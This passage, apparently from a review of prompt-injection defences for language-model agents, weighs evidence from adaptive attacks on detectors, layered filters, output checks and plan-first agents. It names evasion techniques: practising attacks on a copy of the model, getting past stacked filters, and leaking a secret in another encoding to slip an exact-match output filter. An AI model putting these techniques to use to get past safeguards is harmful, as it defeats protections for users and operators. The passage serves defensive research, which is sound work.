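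Kurakin and colleagues also report that less than 1% of the attacks people wrote for an earlier public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Those attacks are a fixed set, so the result is weak evidence of what people could do if they worked on the new models directly. But it means the older finding that people outperform automated search may no longer hold.

A limit on attempts also covers only those that the defender can see. An attacker with access to the same model elsewhere can practise there and submit only the version that works. The replays by Jain and colleagues suggest that this version will often work again.

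### What the attacker knows

Some developers restrict their claims to attackers who don't adapt. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, claims resistance only to injections written without reference to the defended model. Its developers tried a published adaptive attack, but the score that guides the attack stayed at zero in most runs, so the attack had nothing to improve on. They don't count this as robustness and leave open whether the agents resist adaptive attacks.

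Keeping the design secret is a weaker argument for a defence's security. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with information about how MELON works. The contest participants beat every defence without knowing which ones were in place.

### Several layers

Combining defences is the most promising reply, provided that the layers fail for different reasons. An attacker searches for one text that gets past every layer, so the layers' errors are no more independent than those of the bits in a coded label. Nasr and colleagues got past several filters even when the filters were stacked. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) accepts that a stronger filter of the same kind adds little and recommends signals that an attacker can't easily change, such as where the text came from.

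*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses rules to delete suspicious passages before the agent reads them, and a separate check to block harmful actions. The deletion protects the user's task, since an agent that has read an injection may keep working for the attacker even if the check stops the final step. However, one deletion rule looks for the template that the benchmark uses for its injections, so results on that benchmark will make deletion look more effective than it would be against an attacker who writes in another format.

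### Which defences held up in 2026

Several recent detectors have passed adaptive tests run by their own developers. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports no reliable way past its input check, but its tests added known injection patterns to jailbreak prompts and swapped words for synonyms. The synonym attack was meant to defeat one component, but overall detection improved under it, so it is a poor test of the whole system. *SelfGrader* (2026) was tested harder, against several published attacks that use feedback from the detector, and its success rates stayed stable. It still needs to be tested against an attack that someone else designs specifically for it.

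The evidence is stronger for defences that don't depend on a model recognising an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that improved its methods over hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

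This output filter is closer to real error detection than the other text defences, because the defender knows the secret in advance and can search for it exactly. But an exact search for a password misses a reply that gives it in another encoding, a gap that Jain and colleagues found in some of their own scoring checks. The filter also can't help when the harm is an action or a piece of advice that isn't on any list.

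Some agents commit to a plan before they read any outside text, so an injection can't add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their tests because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. These agents can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what they read, such as carrying out a list of requests in an email. An attacker may still be able to change the content that a planned step uses, such as the wording of a summary.
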